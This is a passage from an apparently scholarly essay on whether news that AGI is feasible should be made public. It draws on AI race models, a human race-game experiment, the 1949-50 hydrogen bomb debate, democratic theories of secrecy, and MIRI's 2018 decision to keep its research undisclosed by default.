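| 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0% | 33.3% | 29.6% |
| 3 | 1 | 1.5 | 50.0% | 62.5% | 63.0% |

When two bitter rivals (e = 1, µ = 1.5) know neither team's capability, both choose a safety level of 0.75. If each learns its own capability, the average winner has a capability of 1 and a safety level of 0.5, so the risk doubles from 25% to 50%. Almost all the added risk comes from this step, since also telling each team the other's capability raises the risk by just two percentage points.

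When e and µ are both 0.5, public information is safer than private information. Under private information, the winner's capability averages a third, which gives a safety level of 0.22. Under public information, the gap in capability averages a sixth, which gives a safety level of 0.33. Ignorance is still the safest of the three.

### Not knowing how hard AI is

In a 2013 footnote, Armstrong and colleagues defend the assumption that a team does not know its own capability. They argue that AI researchers have a fairly clear idea of their resources and knowledge but do not know how hard AI is or which routes are likely to lead to it, so the researchers are effectively ignorant of their own ability to build it.

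This footnote connects the model to the argument about feasibility, because credible news of how hard AGI is to build could let each developer work out how far along it is. The race would then move from no information to private information. For the two bitter rivals, that would double the risk, even if nobody had learned how to build AGI.

But the model supports silence less than this suggests. The news would make the race more dangerous only if teams learned from it how their capabilities differ. If it raised every team's estimate of its own capability by the same amount, nothing would change, because only relative scores matter. The model also leaves out the effect that advocates of silence usually have in mind, that doubt deters investment. In this model, somebody always builds the AI and trying costs nothing, so a team has no reason to stay out.

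The model's nearest equivalent to deterrence is the number of teams. If news of feasibility brings a third team into the race between the bitter rivals, the risk rises from 25 to 50 per cent even if all three remain ignorant, the same increase that self-knowledge causes. If the news brings in a third team and also gives the teams self-knowledge, the risk is 62.5 per cent. More teams are not always worse, since under private information and a high µ they make it less likely that a weak, careless team wins. But later work also finds that crowding is dangerous. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues show that splitting an industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed.

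Armstrong and his co-authors thought outsiders had little power over what teams know. They suggested encouraging teams to share their knowledge when capability matters little and enmity is low, and to keep it secret otherwise. They also warned that secrecy can hinder trust and so make agreements harder to reach. In the table, two bitter rivals who keep their capabilities private face a risk of 50 per cent when µ is 1.5. If opening up to each other also halved their enmity, the risk would fall to about 30 per cent. The model takes enmity as given, though, so it offers no evidence that openness would reduce it.

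### When a small lead does not settle the race

In the 2013 model, the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replaced this rule with one in which luck also affects who wins. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, published an earlier version as *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

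In their model two states compete, and the chance that state i beats state j is

e^(m·kᵢ) / (e^(m·kᵢ) + e^(m·kⱼ)),

where k is a state's capability minus its safety and the e here is the usual mathematical constant, not enmity. The number m is the decisiveness of the race. At zero the race is a coin toss, and as m grows without limit the model turns into the 2013 one. At m = 6, a lead of 0.1 gives a state about a 65 per cent chance of winning.

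The 2013 finding that knowing nothing is never riskier than knowing only one's own capability still holds. But public information is more dangerous than private information only when the race is highly decisive. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with strong enmity (0.9) and µ at 1.44, public information becomes the more dangerous of the two at m = 6, and below that point openness between rivals is safer.

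Openness makes states compete less if they discover they are far apart, but it makes them cut corners to get ahead if they discover they are close. As luck plays a larger part, cutting corners gives less advantage, and close rivals who know each other's positions quickly become more careful. Under private information, a weak state still gambles because it does not know how it compares with its rivals, so its behaviour changes more slowly.

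A wide gap does not always reduce the risk, however. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find that a lagging state waits until it catches up before using a risky technology, if the rivalry is moderate or the laggard is not very capable. A larger gap raises the risk between bitter enemies, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues' account of this line of work.

They illustrate their own model with the missile race of the 1950s. Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", hoping the Americans would give up. The US Air Force could not check, believed it was far behind, and built faster. When the Americans learned the truth in 1961, they had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The launch of Sputnik, which everyone could see, also sped up a race, in that case between rivals who were nearly level. These cases were chosen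 to illustrate the model, so they do not test it. But the missile race suggests that an unverifiable boast can be worse than silence or proof, which is relevant when a company announces that it knows how to build AGI.

News about whether AGI can be built can also do harm by making a race more decisive. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to become more decisive as uncertainty about the technology shrinks. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from a pound to 44 tons. By 1942 the range had narrowed enough for the Americans to forecast how long the work would take, and they invested heavily. If AGI follows the same pattern, openness about rivals' positions would become more dangerous as the race went on.

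### News that AGI is possible and news that it is dangerous

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose whether to race to superintelligence or pause. It defines superintelligence as a system that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all economically relevant domains, which is a higher bar than AGI. In the model, a state that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of the system, while a state that pauses and still wins has no such risk.

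The harm from losing control, C, is measured relative to the benefit of winning safely, which is set to 1. Unlike the 2013 model, this one allows for a disaster far worse than losing to a rival. The other key quantity is σ, which the authors call technological uncertainty and interpret as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible. A state that races against an equally capable state that pauses wins about 82 per cent of the time when σ is 0.1, but about 68 per cent when σ is 0.2.

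For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest, their formulas give these thresholds:

| σ | A state pauses if its rival pauses | A state pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | C above 1.6 | C above 8.9 |
| 0.2 | C above 0.8 | C above 2.2 |

Between the two thresholds, both states would rather pause together than race together, but each must trust the other to pause. Below the lower threshold, they race. States are therefore more likely to race when they are less uncertain, and more likely to pause the worse they think losing control would be.

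Publicity can therefore encourage either a race or a pause. Suppose σ is 0.2 and both governments put C at 1, so that a joint pause would hold if they trusted each other. A famous laboratory then convinces them that superintelligence is within reach, and σ falls to 0.1. Now they race, unless the same announcement persuades them that C is above 1.6. A speaker who conveys the technology's power but not its danger does the most harm. In practice, the two messages often arrive together.

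The paper's interpretation of σ is open to question. In its equations, one of the two states always ends up with superintelligence, and σ only represents uncertainty about which one. Mathematically, σ is the inverse of Emery-Xu's decisiveness, so a σ of 0.1 corresponds to an m of 10. A government could be certain that AGI is possible and still have no idea who will get there first. In that case σ would stay high, and the government's certainty would be no reason to race. In this model, confidence that a head start wins favours racing.

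Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived harm from losing control has been rising. They cite the 2023 open letter with more than 30,000 signatures calling for a six-month pause, a poll that year in which 43 per cent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI might cause human extinction, and the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park. This is good evidence of concern, but it doesn't show whether any government thinks losing control would be 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good.

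They also assume that both states see the same cost, and leave differing beliefs for later work. This assumption matters for public warnings, which may reach one country and not another. If σ is 0.1 and only one of two equal states is frightened enough to pause whatever its rival does, the rival races and usually wins, so the chance of catastrophe falls only from 15 to about 12 per cent.

### How people behave in a race game

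All these results assume players who calculate perfectly. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had real people play a simple race online and analysed the choices of 338 of them. Each played a company competing against one other participant. In every round a player chose Safe, which moved the company forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved it one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The game lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last.

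Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. But a winner who had played Unsafe might suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The risk grew with the share of Unsafe choices, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

After the first round, players chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, and 56 per cent of the time when it was 60 or 90 per cent. The researchers had predicted that people would be more careful at 90 per cent than at 60, and that a person's general taste for risk would matter, but the results supported neither prediction. The best predictor of an Unsafe choice was an Unsafe choice by the opponent in the previous round, which more than doubled the odds in the simpler analyses.

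The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker than the evidence that people copy each other. The researchers looked at race position only after their main predictions had failed. When both players had just chosen Safe, the one behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). After a player's own Unsafe move, the estimated relationship was reversed.

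Each player could see the rival's moves and progress, so the experiment cannot show whether hiding them would have made people more careful. A setback also hurt only the player who had it, whereas an AI disaster would hurt everybody. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) repeats the game with leading language models in place of people and reports that the models play more extreme strategies than humans do.

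### Seeing a rival slow down too late

If competitors copy each other, a firm that slows down may persuade its rival to slow down too, provided the rival notices. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that keep advancing until they choose to stop for good. Every advance risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits. When the risk is high enough, each firm wants to stop if the other does.

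If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point. If the news is delayed, the firm that stops first falls behind while its rival keeps racing, and the danger continues. If the delay is long enough, racing until disaster becomes an equilibrium, although equilibria in which both firms stop also remain. In one numerical example, this happens only if the average delay is more than 15 times as long as racing would be expected to take to cause disaster.

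Distrust makes matters worse, and more transparency does not always help. Suppose each firm thinks there is only about an 8 per cent chance that its rival would ever stop. With the same illustrative numbers and an average delay of three units before a firm learns that its rival has stopped, the firms can still agree to stop together. If the delay shortens to one unit, every equilibrium ends in disaster, because each firm prefers to keep going until it has proof that the other has stopped. At half a unit, the rival would learn of a stop soon enough that stopping first makes sense.

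Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026) models firms that can slow down and speed up again. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and disaster becomes possible when the leading firm gets ahead of it. If the danger is low, firms race regardless of how much they can see of each other's progress. If it is high, they can keep pace with safety research even when they see that progress late. At intermediate levels of danger, restraint lasts only if the delay between building a model internally and deploying it is short. If safety research moves at half the firms' top speed, a firm that secretly races for a year gains a lead worth six months of full-speed work before its rival can react. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay.

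This result differs from the 2013 finding because Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to a rival's restraint by holding back too. Teams in the 2013 model choose only once, so a leader who learns that a rival is close can only take less care. Fudenberg and Koh's result supports letting rivals verify each other's progress, which an inspector could arrange without telling the public anything.

### Nobody votes in these models

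The players in all these models are teams, firms or states. None of the models includes citizens who might learn that AGI was feasible and elect a government to regulate it, or a regulator who needs to know what the firms know. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that racing tends to promote secrecy, which makes it harder to hold a robust public debate about the risks. The formal models leave out this harm because they do not include public debate.

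The omission could change the answer. If a regulator could hold every team in the 2013 model to a safety level of at least 0.9, the risk of disaster would never exceed 10 per cent, whatever the teams knew about one another. Without such a rule, the risk for the two bitter rivals was 25 to 52 per cent. Voters are unlikely to demand such a rule for a technology they think is impossible. Fudenberg and Koh similarly assume that firms care only about their own profits, and note that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms also considered society's losses. Liability laws might make them do so, but legislators would have to pass those laws first.

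An informed public might also make things worse. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that they treat each country as a single rational actor, even though a governing party also has elections to win and may favour short-term decisions against the country's long-term interest. Voters who heard that a rival was close to superintelligence might well reward the candidate who promised to get there first.

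Finally, the models measure outcomes only by the players' payoffs and the chance of disaster. By that standard, a secret race with a 25 per cent risk of disaster is better than a public one with a 52 per cent risk, even though the people who would die in a disaster never had a chance to object to the secret race.

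## The hydrogen bomb, 1949 to 1950, and the democratic objection to secret decisions

The race models leave out citizens, and the American government nearly left them out too when it decided to build a hydrogen bomb. President Truman made the decision in January 1950, after a debate that officials had tried to keep secret. Nobody knew then whether the weapon would work, and in that respect the case is closer to AGI than the wartime fission project is. Political theorists have since used nuclear decisions to work out what a government owes citizens when it decides in secret, and other writers have made similar demands about AGI.

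The debate began when the United States detected the first Soviet atomic test. *The leak that brought the H-bomb debate out of the cold* (Wellerstein, 2021) describes how Truman was at first inclined to keep the discovery quiet to avoid a panic. His advisers talked him out of it, among them David Lilienthal, head of the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that ran the weapons programme. Edward Teller and Lewis Strauss, one of the agency's five commissioners, then pushed for an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb, which insiders called the Super. It would use a fission bomb to ignite deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Deuterium is cheap and a designer can keep adding it, so the only limit on the size of the explosion would be what a plane or ship could carry.

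### What the advisers wanted the public to hear

The agency asked its scientific advisers, the General Advisory Committee (1949), for an opinion. J. Robert Oppenheimer chaired the committee, whose members included Fermi and Rabi, and it met on October 29 and 30. The eight members present thought that an imaginative and concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. They also thought that theory could not settle whether the Super was feasible, and that no experiment short of an actual test would add much confidence, so America would have to build one to find out.

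None of the eight endorsed a high-priority programme. Six, including Oppenheimer, wanted an unqualified commitment not to build the Super, which they said might become a weapon of genocide. Fermi and Rabi also condemned it, but would have made the commitment depend on the Soviet response. The majority's advice went further than opposing a crash programme, which is how people often describe it. In testimony reported in Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, Oppenheimer later agreed that the majority had opposed the programme itself, but added that they had told the commissioners their opposition could not be permanent.

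The committee also recommended declassifying enough for the government to make a public statement. The government could name deuterium as the main source of energy, but need not discuss how to ignite it or the role of tritium, another form of hydrogen. It would explain how destructive the weapon would be, that the weapon had no known peaceful use, and that nobody could explore the idea without developing and firing a bomb.

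The majority of the same advisers wrote that mankind would be better off without a demonstration that such a weapon could work, at least until world opinion changed. This is consistent with telling the public that the Super might be possible, because a rival learns much less from hearing that than from seeing one explode. Teller had taken a different view of the risk in a 1945 letter to Fermi, where he wrote that if the bomb was possible, scientists could only delay it by some years, and that international control would be more stable if people knew the full extent of the problem.

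In the first half of November 1949, Lilienthal sent Truman the commissioners' own views (Lilienthal 1949, in *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*). All five were convinced that public discussion was inescapable, necessary and desirable. They warned that if the president did not supply the essential facts, people would argue from leaks and conjecture. They agreed that general discussion would release no secrets, because the principles of the reaction were so well known. They also agreed that the Russians could probably develop the bomb about as quickly as America could.

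The commissioners disagreed about whether to build the Super and when to tell the public. Lilienthal, Sumner Pike and Henry Smyth, who had written the official history of the wartime project, wanted Truman to reject the Super for the time being and say so publicly as soon as feasible. Smyth thought that a decision either way "cannot and should not be secret". Strauss and Gordon Dean wanted to approach Moscow through secret diplomatic channels first. If that failed and the military agreed, they would go ahead with the bomb and announce it. Dean feared that a public renunciation would give the Soviet Union a potential monopoly. Under his plan, the public would have learned of the Super only after the government had decided.

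### The senator's slip

The secret was already out by then, though hardly anyone had noticed. On November 1 Edwin Johnson, a Colorado senator on the congressional committee that oversaw the nuclear programme, had argued in a television debate that there was not too much secrecy about atomic energy. When his questioner asked why America should go on guarding what the Russians already knew, Johnson replied that American scientists wanted a bomb with a thousand times the effect of the one dropped on Nagasaki, and that this was the big secret they were so anxious to tell the world. Wellerstein concludes from the transcript that Johnson was rambling to win an argument rather than leaking the secret on purpose.

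The Washington Post put the story on its front page on November 18, and Time reported that tipsters in Washington insisted scientists were working on "the hydrogen bomb". Truman was furious and demanded that the congressional committee stop its leaks, but more followed. For the next ten weeks, people inside and outside the government argued over whether to build the bomb. The advisers met again in early December, and none of them wanted to change his view. The public didn't see their report during the debate because it stayed secret until the 1970s.

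On January 31, 1950, Truman announced that he had directed the agency to continue work on all forms of atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb. Lilienthal argued against it to the end. According to Lilienthal's diary, Truman answered that they could have re-examined the question quietly if Johnson had not spoken, but people were now so excited that he had no choice except to go ahead. Wellerstein thinks the leak probably did force the decision, since Congress and the public strongly favoured the bomb.

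Truman's claim that publicity ruled out restraint can be cited against public debate, but he was explaining himself to a man he had just overruled. The National Security Council had recommended making the bomb, and the congressional committee was pushing for it regardless of publicity. The public had heard about the weapon's size from a senator, but not the advisers' doubts about whether it would work and whether America needed it. This was the kind of discussion the commissioners had warned about. Nobody can know whether Americans, so soon after the Soviet test, would have wanted the bomb any less if they had read the advisers' reasons.

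The doubts were well founded. In August 1950, seven months after the announcement, Los Alamos' *Status of the Thermonuclear Program* (1950) reported that it was still impossible to tell whether any thermonuclear weapon was feasible or economically sensible. Teller's work showed in 1951 that one was feasible. According to Milestone Documents' *General Advisory Committee Report on the Building of the H-Bomb*, Oppenheimer then dropped his opposition, largely because he thought the Soviets would inevitably build one. The United States tested its first hydrogen bomb in 1952. Milestone Documents dates the first Soviet one to 1955, though the Soviet Union had exploded a smaller, partly thermonuclear device in 1953.

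### Dahl's case against guardians

Robert Dahl, a political scientist at Yale, wrote in a 1953 essay that secrecy had given a few people control over nuclear decisions that probably affected more lives than any old-fashioned authoritarian leader ever had. The essay is excerpted in Arms Control Wonk's *The Well-Read Wonk on Democracy & the Bomb* (2016). Dahl did not think openness alone would solve the problem, because even without secrecy, atomic energy seemed to present choices that defied wide popular understanding and control.

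Dahl (1985), in *Las armas nucleares*, a Spanish abridgement of his book *Controlling Nuclear Weapons*, argued against guardianship, or rule by a few people thought to know best. He chose nuclear weapons as the strongest case for guardianship, because few subjects are as complex and none matters as much. To deserve their power, guardians would need moral understanding, technical knowledge and the will to pursue the public good instead of their own.

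Dahl began with moral understanding. Someone has to decide whether it is permissible to risk a nuclear war to deter one, which targets are acceptable, and when surrender would be better than fighting on. A career in weapons strategy gives no one special skill at answering such questions, and Dahl suspected it might dull a person's moral sense.

Dahl also thought that technical knowledge settled less than people supposed. American planners had fitted missiles with several independently aimed warheads, and the Russians did the same, which made arms control harder, as critics relying on common sense had predicted. Dahl also cited a review of forecasting research that found little benefit from expertise. Better experts would not solve the problem, because policies also involve choices between different kinds of risk. One strategy might offer a substantial chance of avoiding nuclear war indefinitely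 but kill nearly all Americans if it failed, while another might make war more likely but kill about a quarter of them if war came. Dahl denied that there could be an expert answer to which is better. There is a similar choice between building AGI soon, in the hope of large benefits and at some risk of catastrophe, and building it later or never.

On the will to pursue the public good, Dahl distinguished delegated authority, which the people can take back, from the authority of true guardians, which they could take back only by revolution. A defender of secrecy can fairly reply that Truman's officials were not guardians in this sense, because voters had elected Truman and could remove him. An elected president can also bring ordinary moral judgement to a secret meeting without telling the country what the meeting is about. But this reply assumes that voters can take back the authority they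 have delegated, and they cannot hold anyone to account for a decision they have never heard of.

### Can a secret have democratic consent?

The political theorist Dennis Thompson took up this problem in *Democratic Secrecy* (1999). Democratic policies need the consent of citizens, who must also be able to hold officials to account. Yet some policies work only in secret, and for these "the act of evaluating defeats the policy" (Thompson, quoted in Chinen, *Secrecy and Democratic Decisions*, 2009). Citizens must therefore choose between openness, which rules out some policies they would have wanted, and secrecy, which takes away their means of judging what officials do.

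Thompson's answer was that officials may keep a secret if they admit they are keeping one. *Why states have no right to privacy* (Mokrosinska 2018) explains that they must also give their reasons in general terms and disclose how they adopt secret policies. Citizens can then object to the secrecy without knowing the secret. Thompson's requirement goes further than Kant's publicity principle, which may leave room for actual secrecy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

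Truman did not meet Thompson's standard. Along with the public announcement of January 31, he issued a top-secret directive that repeated the announcement's instructions and also forbade officials to release any more information about the hydrogen bomb without his approval. The public learned that the programme existed, but not that he had imposed this restriction.

Thompson's solution is harder to apply to the feasibility of AGI. A government can admit that it has spy satellites without revealing what they photograph, but a company that announces a rule against disclosing that AGI is near reveals that it is near. The company could avoid this by adopting a blanket policy of not commenting on timelines early enough, and people could then object to the policy. But they would have to decide whether to accept it without knowing how much it kept from them.

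Mokrosinska argues that Thompson asks for more than democratic authority requires. Citizens have a duty to obey a law because a legitimate procedure produced it, even if they dislike its content. She argues that if they can authorise a law without judging its content, they can also authorise a policy without knowing its content, provided officials stay within agreed limits. She concedes that accountability remains a powerful objection, and that Thompson's openness about secrecy only partly answers it.

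Mokrosinska applies similar reasoning to the right to know itself in *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* (2018). She argues that even if people have a human right to the information they need to make autonomous choices, they will disagree about which information that is, and in a democracy such disagreements have to be settled politically. She concludes that people have no right to information that political decision-makers authoritatively withhold. This argument defends secrecy under laws that a legislature has passed, but it does not obviously defend a company or a group of worried researchers that decides on its own authority that the public should not hear about AGI.

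In *Secrets* (1982), the philosopher Sissela Bok gave individuals considerable control over what they reveal about themselves, but placed the burden of justifying secrecy on those who hold power over others. She also recognised that secrecy has uses, and Chinen lists three: it lets officials consider a plan before the public sees it, preserves surprise, and protects confidences. The need to deliberate could justify a private meeting of Oppenheimer's committee, but hardly years of silence about whether AGI is feasible.

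The case for that silence depends on preventing a catastrophe, and under Bok's rule a powerful organisation would need evidence that silence does so. The race models do not provide that evidence, because they support secrecy under some assumptions and openness under others. Advocates of silence may reply that a catastrophe is irreversible, so the burden of proof should fall on whoever wants to speak. Chinen compares the argument for protecting intelligence sources to the precautionary principle, which he says is little help with some decisions. This is one such decision, because keeping the public ignorant could also contribute to an irreversible catastrophe if it prevents regulation.

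### Who gave permission to build AGI?

Several writers have made similar democratic arguments about AGI and other existential risks. *Democratising Risk* (2021), by Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, criticised researchers who study human extinction for relying on an unrepresentative moral outlook, and called on them to make their policy recommendations more democratic. This criticism applies to people who warn about AGI as well as people who build it. It also applies to researchers who keep quiet for the good of humanity, because they are making a moral choice on behalf of everyone else.

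In *AGI and Democracy* (2024), Seth Lazar and Alex Pascal treated the pursuit of AGI as a question for democratic decision. Sigal Samuel argued similarly in a 2024 Vox essay that companies trying to build AGI should first get the public's permission. She rejected the idea that using the companies' products amounts to consent. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe has not agreed to the creation of a system that could replace most human work, and may not know that the company intends to build one. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and strong public support. By Dahl's argument, the scientific consensus alone would not be enough.

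Johannes Himmelreich, in *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023), opposed calls for more people to take part in more decisions about AI. He argued that wider participation answers no real demand for legitimacy, duplicates existing institutions and uses resources in ways that can themselves be unjust. He preferred to improve the democratic quality of the bodies that already carry out public decisions. This is a good objection to putting every design choice to a vote but a weaker one to informing people, because existing institutions can govern AGI only if they know that somebody is close to building it.

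### Companies, voters and foreigners

A company might also say that it owes the public less than a government does, and Mokrosinska's account of privacy helps to explain why. She accepts that groups may have a right to privacy against outsiders, but denies it to governments because they are accountable to citizens, just as a stockbroker cannot tell a ruined client that what he did with her money was his private business. Citizens do not elect an AI company to act for them, so most of them are not its clients in this sense.

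However, privacy protects matters that are nobody else's legitimate concern. A project that its own builders think could endanger everyone is not such a matter, though a soft drink recipe may be. The company's secrecy is also harder to justify because nobody elected its executives. Truman at least had to face voters, whereas citizens who object to a company's plans can act only through the law, and to do that they need to know the plans.

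Others doubt that voters could make sensible use of the information. Lilienthal thought Americans already badly overvalued atomic weapons as a cheap and easy solution to their security problems, yet he still wanted the president to give them the facts. Voters did not have to understand how to ignite deuterium to have a view on a bomb that could destroy a hundred square miles. They also can't simply defer to specialists on AGI, since *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* describes current assessments of AI capabilities as imprecise and frequently off target. Still, an informed public may choose badly, as Truman's advisers would have said it did in 1950. The public has a right to know even if it chooses badly, but anyone who defends that right should expect to lose some of the arguments that follow.

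Telling one nation's voters would also leave out most of the people affected. In *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box*, van Buuren argues that no single state can govern nuclear weapons democratically, because their use would affect people far beyond its borders who have no say. Testing already affected such people, because America exploded its hydrogen bombs in the Marshall Islands, whose residents could not vote in American elections. AGI would likewise affect people in every country, including those where nobody is building it.

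This makes the conflict between the right to know and the fear of a race harder to avoid. If everyone affected has the right, people in rival countries have it too, and nobody can honour it while keeping them ignorant. Telling only a government's own legislators may be a reasonable compromise, but it does not satisfy the right. Van Buuren separates limits on democracy that come from the nature of nuclear weapons from limits that governments choose. A leader under missile attack may have only minutes to respond, which leaves no time for consultation. Secrecy, on her analysis, depends on assumptions about strategy that governments could change. Truman had much longer than minutes, about four months between announcing the Soviet test and deciding on the Super, and companies have spent years trying to build AGI.

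### Whether the right covers feasibility

A critic could accept most of this and still deny that the public has a right to know whether AGI is feasible. On this view, citizens are entitled to know what powerful people decide and what risks those people impose on them. Feasibility is a fact about the world, or more often somebody's opinion about it, rather than a decision or a risk, and people have no general duty to publish their opinions. A graduate student who becomes convinced that AGI is near has no power over anyone, so Bok's burden of proof does not fall on her.

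That seems right about the student, but not about an organisation that acts on its opinion. Lilienthal, Pike and Smyth wanted the president's statement to include the prospects of producing the Super, because the odds were part of the decision. Citizens who knew only how destructive the bomb would be could not tell whether the government was paying for a near certainty or a gamble, or how worried to be about a Soviet programme. Similarly, a company trying to build AGI cannot tell people how much risk it is imposing on them without saying how likely it thinks it is to succeed.

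Secrecy about feasibility can also hide doubt. In 1949 the public heard about a bomb a thousand times as powerful as the last one, while the advisers' uncertainty about whether anyone could build it stayed classified. A company that has raised money by promising AGI has a reason to conceal evidence that AGI is far away, although people who argue about AGI usually assume that the dangerous secret would be that it is close. Citizens whose government is being urged to join a race would want to see both kinds of evidence.

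The most defensible right to know therefore covers feasibility estimates that governments and companies are using to make large commitments. It would require a company spending billions of dollars on AGI to say how soon it expects to succeed and roughly why, without revealing its methods, but it would not have required Szilard to publish his speculations in 1935. Disclosure may also give away less by the time a programme is that large, since the commissioners expected that America could not hide an all-out programme to build the Super. The right is weakest when a few people believe that AGI is possible but nobody has yet paid for an attempt, which is also when silence might do the most to prevent a race.

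## Silence about AGI in the safety community, and the 2019 dispute over it

In the 2010s the people most worried about AGI formed a small community of researchers, writers and donors. Few of them had power over anybody else, so by the argument above they owed the public less than a government or a large company would. Some withheld research that they feared would help somebody build AGI, and a few kept quiet about their belief that AGI might come soon. There is much better evidence for the first practice than for the second. MIRI became the best-known group to keep its research private, but it said openly that AGI was a likely cause of catastrophe.

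### Early reasons for keeping research private

*Pascal's Muggle* (2013), an essay by MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, discusses how a rational machine should treat tiny probabilities of enormous stakes. One reader, who liked the essay enough to send MIRI five dollars, remarked that Yudkowsky seemed to consider a lot of MIRI's work too dangerous to describe in public.

Yudkowsky, evidently replying himself, said that it was not a lot, and that as far as he knew nobody yet had any imminently dangerous knowledge. His reason for not sharing was that projects to build "friendly" AI, which would be safe by design, needed to build up a long-term advantage over everyone else trying to build AGI, and could never do so if they published every line of research until it became dangerous. Another reader doubted that this could work, arguing that a group can hide a small trade secret but not a large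 body of knowledge that people have to keep developing. Somebody then asked how much money it would take to publish more of the harmless research. The answer was that danger was almost never the obstacle. Writing things up was hard, and MIRI might not find the right person to do it even with $100,000 a year to pay one.

This is closer to a company protecting its lead than to Bostrom's idea of an information hazard. *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), a transcript published by the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, helps to explain why Yudkowsky thought a lead mattered. He had never had much hope of going to some random AGI project thirty years later, just before it destroyed the world, and giving it results that would make its AI safe. He thought the project would need to have worked with safety in mind from the start. On that view, publishing safety research does little to help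 careless developers, because they cannot add it to a system they have already designed. Jacob Steinhardt, one of the sceptics in the room, answered that the more technical work researchers did on safety, the later a developer could add it. If he was right, the case for publishing was stronger, because an ordinary laboratory could use the results.

*Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* says that an adequate AGI project needs "closure", the willingness and ability to keep its research private, and asks whether the project's board accepts this. One sign of improvement would be a contract giving control of the intellectual property to researchers who understood the dangers instead of to the board. Elon Musk, then on OpenAI's board, fell well short of the standard for closure in December 2015, since he apparently wanted to open-source superhuman AI.

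*FAI Research Constraints and AGI Side Effects* used simple models to set an upper limit on how much AGI knowledge a project could produce per unit of safety knowledge and still do good. To take invented numbers, suppose the rest of the world produces 50 units of AGI knowledge and one unit of safety knowledge each year. A project then publishes work containing ten units of AGI knowledge and one of safety knowledge. This brings safe AI forward by a year and dangerous AI by about ten weeks, so publication is a clear gain. By this arithmetic, a small group in a fast-moving field can reveal quite a lot. But it counts every unit equally, and MIRI worried about the rare insight that might open up a new way to build AGI.

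### MIRI's policy of November 2018

MIRI turned its preference into a formal policy in November 2018, when its executive director, Nate Soares (2018), announced in a strategy update that most of its research would become "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside MIRI unless somebody explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit.

Rather than training large neural networks, MIRI was looking for new foundations for optimisation, the process by which a system searches for good ways to reach a goal. It wanted methods that people could understand better than those behind modern AI. Soares called the aim "deconfusion", by which he meant becoming able to think about a topic without constantly talking nonsense.

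Soares used two comparisons to explain why such abstract work might be dangerous. Interval arithmetic computes an upper and a lower bound for each quantity instead of a single number, which guarantees a maximum error but does not make calculations faster. If MIRI's discoveries were like that, it should spread them as widely as possible so that AGI developers would use them. Probability theory alone cannot recognise a photograph of a cat, but it was central to the discovery of machine learning. If MIRI's discoveries were like probability theory, publishing them might help people build AGI whether or not they cared about safety. Soares thought it very difficult to tell in advance which other ideas an insight might lead to, and concluded that MIRI should delay releases, potentially for a very long time.

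This worry was strongest if AGI was far away. If existing methods were already close to producing AGI, MIRI's theories would have little time to influence how anyone built it, so publishing them would be less dangerous. Many people at MIRI thought short timelines were at least plausible, but they disagreed among themselves, and Soares did not want a course of action that was safe only if timelines were short. Because the main safety argument for the policy depended on the possibility that plenty of time was left, the policy was not evidence that MIRI had secretly concluded AGI was near.

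Much of the case for privacy was about helping MIRI's researchers work better, not about keeping dangerous results from getting out. The researchers had noticed that they avoided ideas whose consequences they had not thought through, in case the ideas proved useful for building AGI. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would leave the room. Soares also wanted them to stop spending effort on how their work would look to outsiders, most of whom, he thought, were getting little from it anyway. He compared MIRI's work to Michael Faraday's notebooks, which held hundreds of pages of observations on electricity and magnetism that James Clerk Maxwell later reduced to a few equations. In his view, other scientists could wait for the equations. The evidence for these benefits came from the researchers' own reports, and Soares did not claim that his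 argument would persuade every rational person.

He admitted that the policy would have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit and raise money, outsiders would give it less feedback, and its insights would no longer speed up other people's safety research. He said MIRI could now accept these drawbacks because it had more funding than before and was leaving outreach to others. The policy also allowed MIRI to share a finding with a few trusted groups instead of with everyone.

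In the same update, MIRI said that it saw AGI as a likely cause of existential catastrophe and that many of its staff were somewhat alarmed by the speed of recent progress. A rival who read it would have learned that serious people thought AGI was possible and perhaps close, but nothing about how to build it. MIRI had also announced its rule and given its reasons, which is what Dennis Thompson asks of officials who keep secrets. By the standards of the last section, this secrecy was defensible, and much easier to justify than concealing the prospect of AGI would have been.
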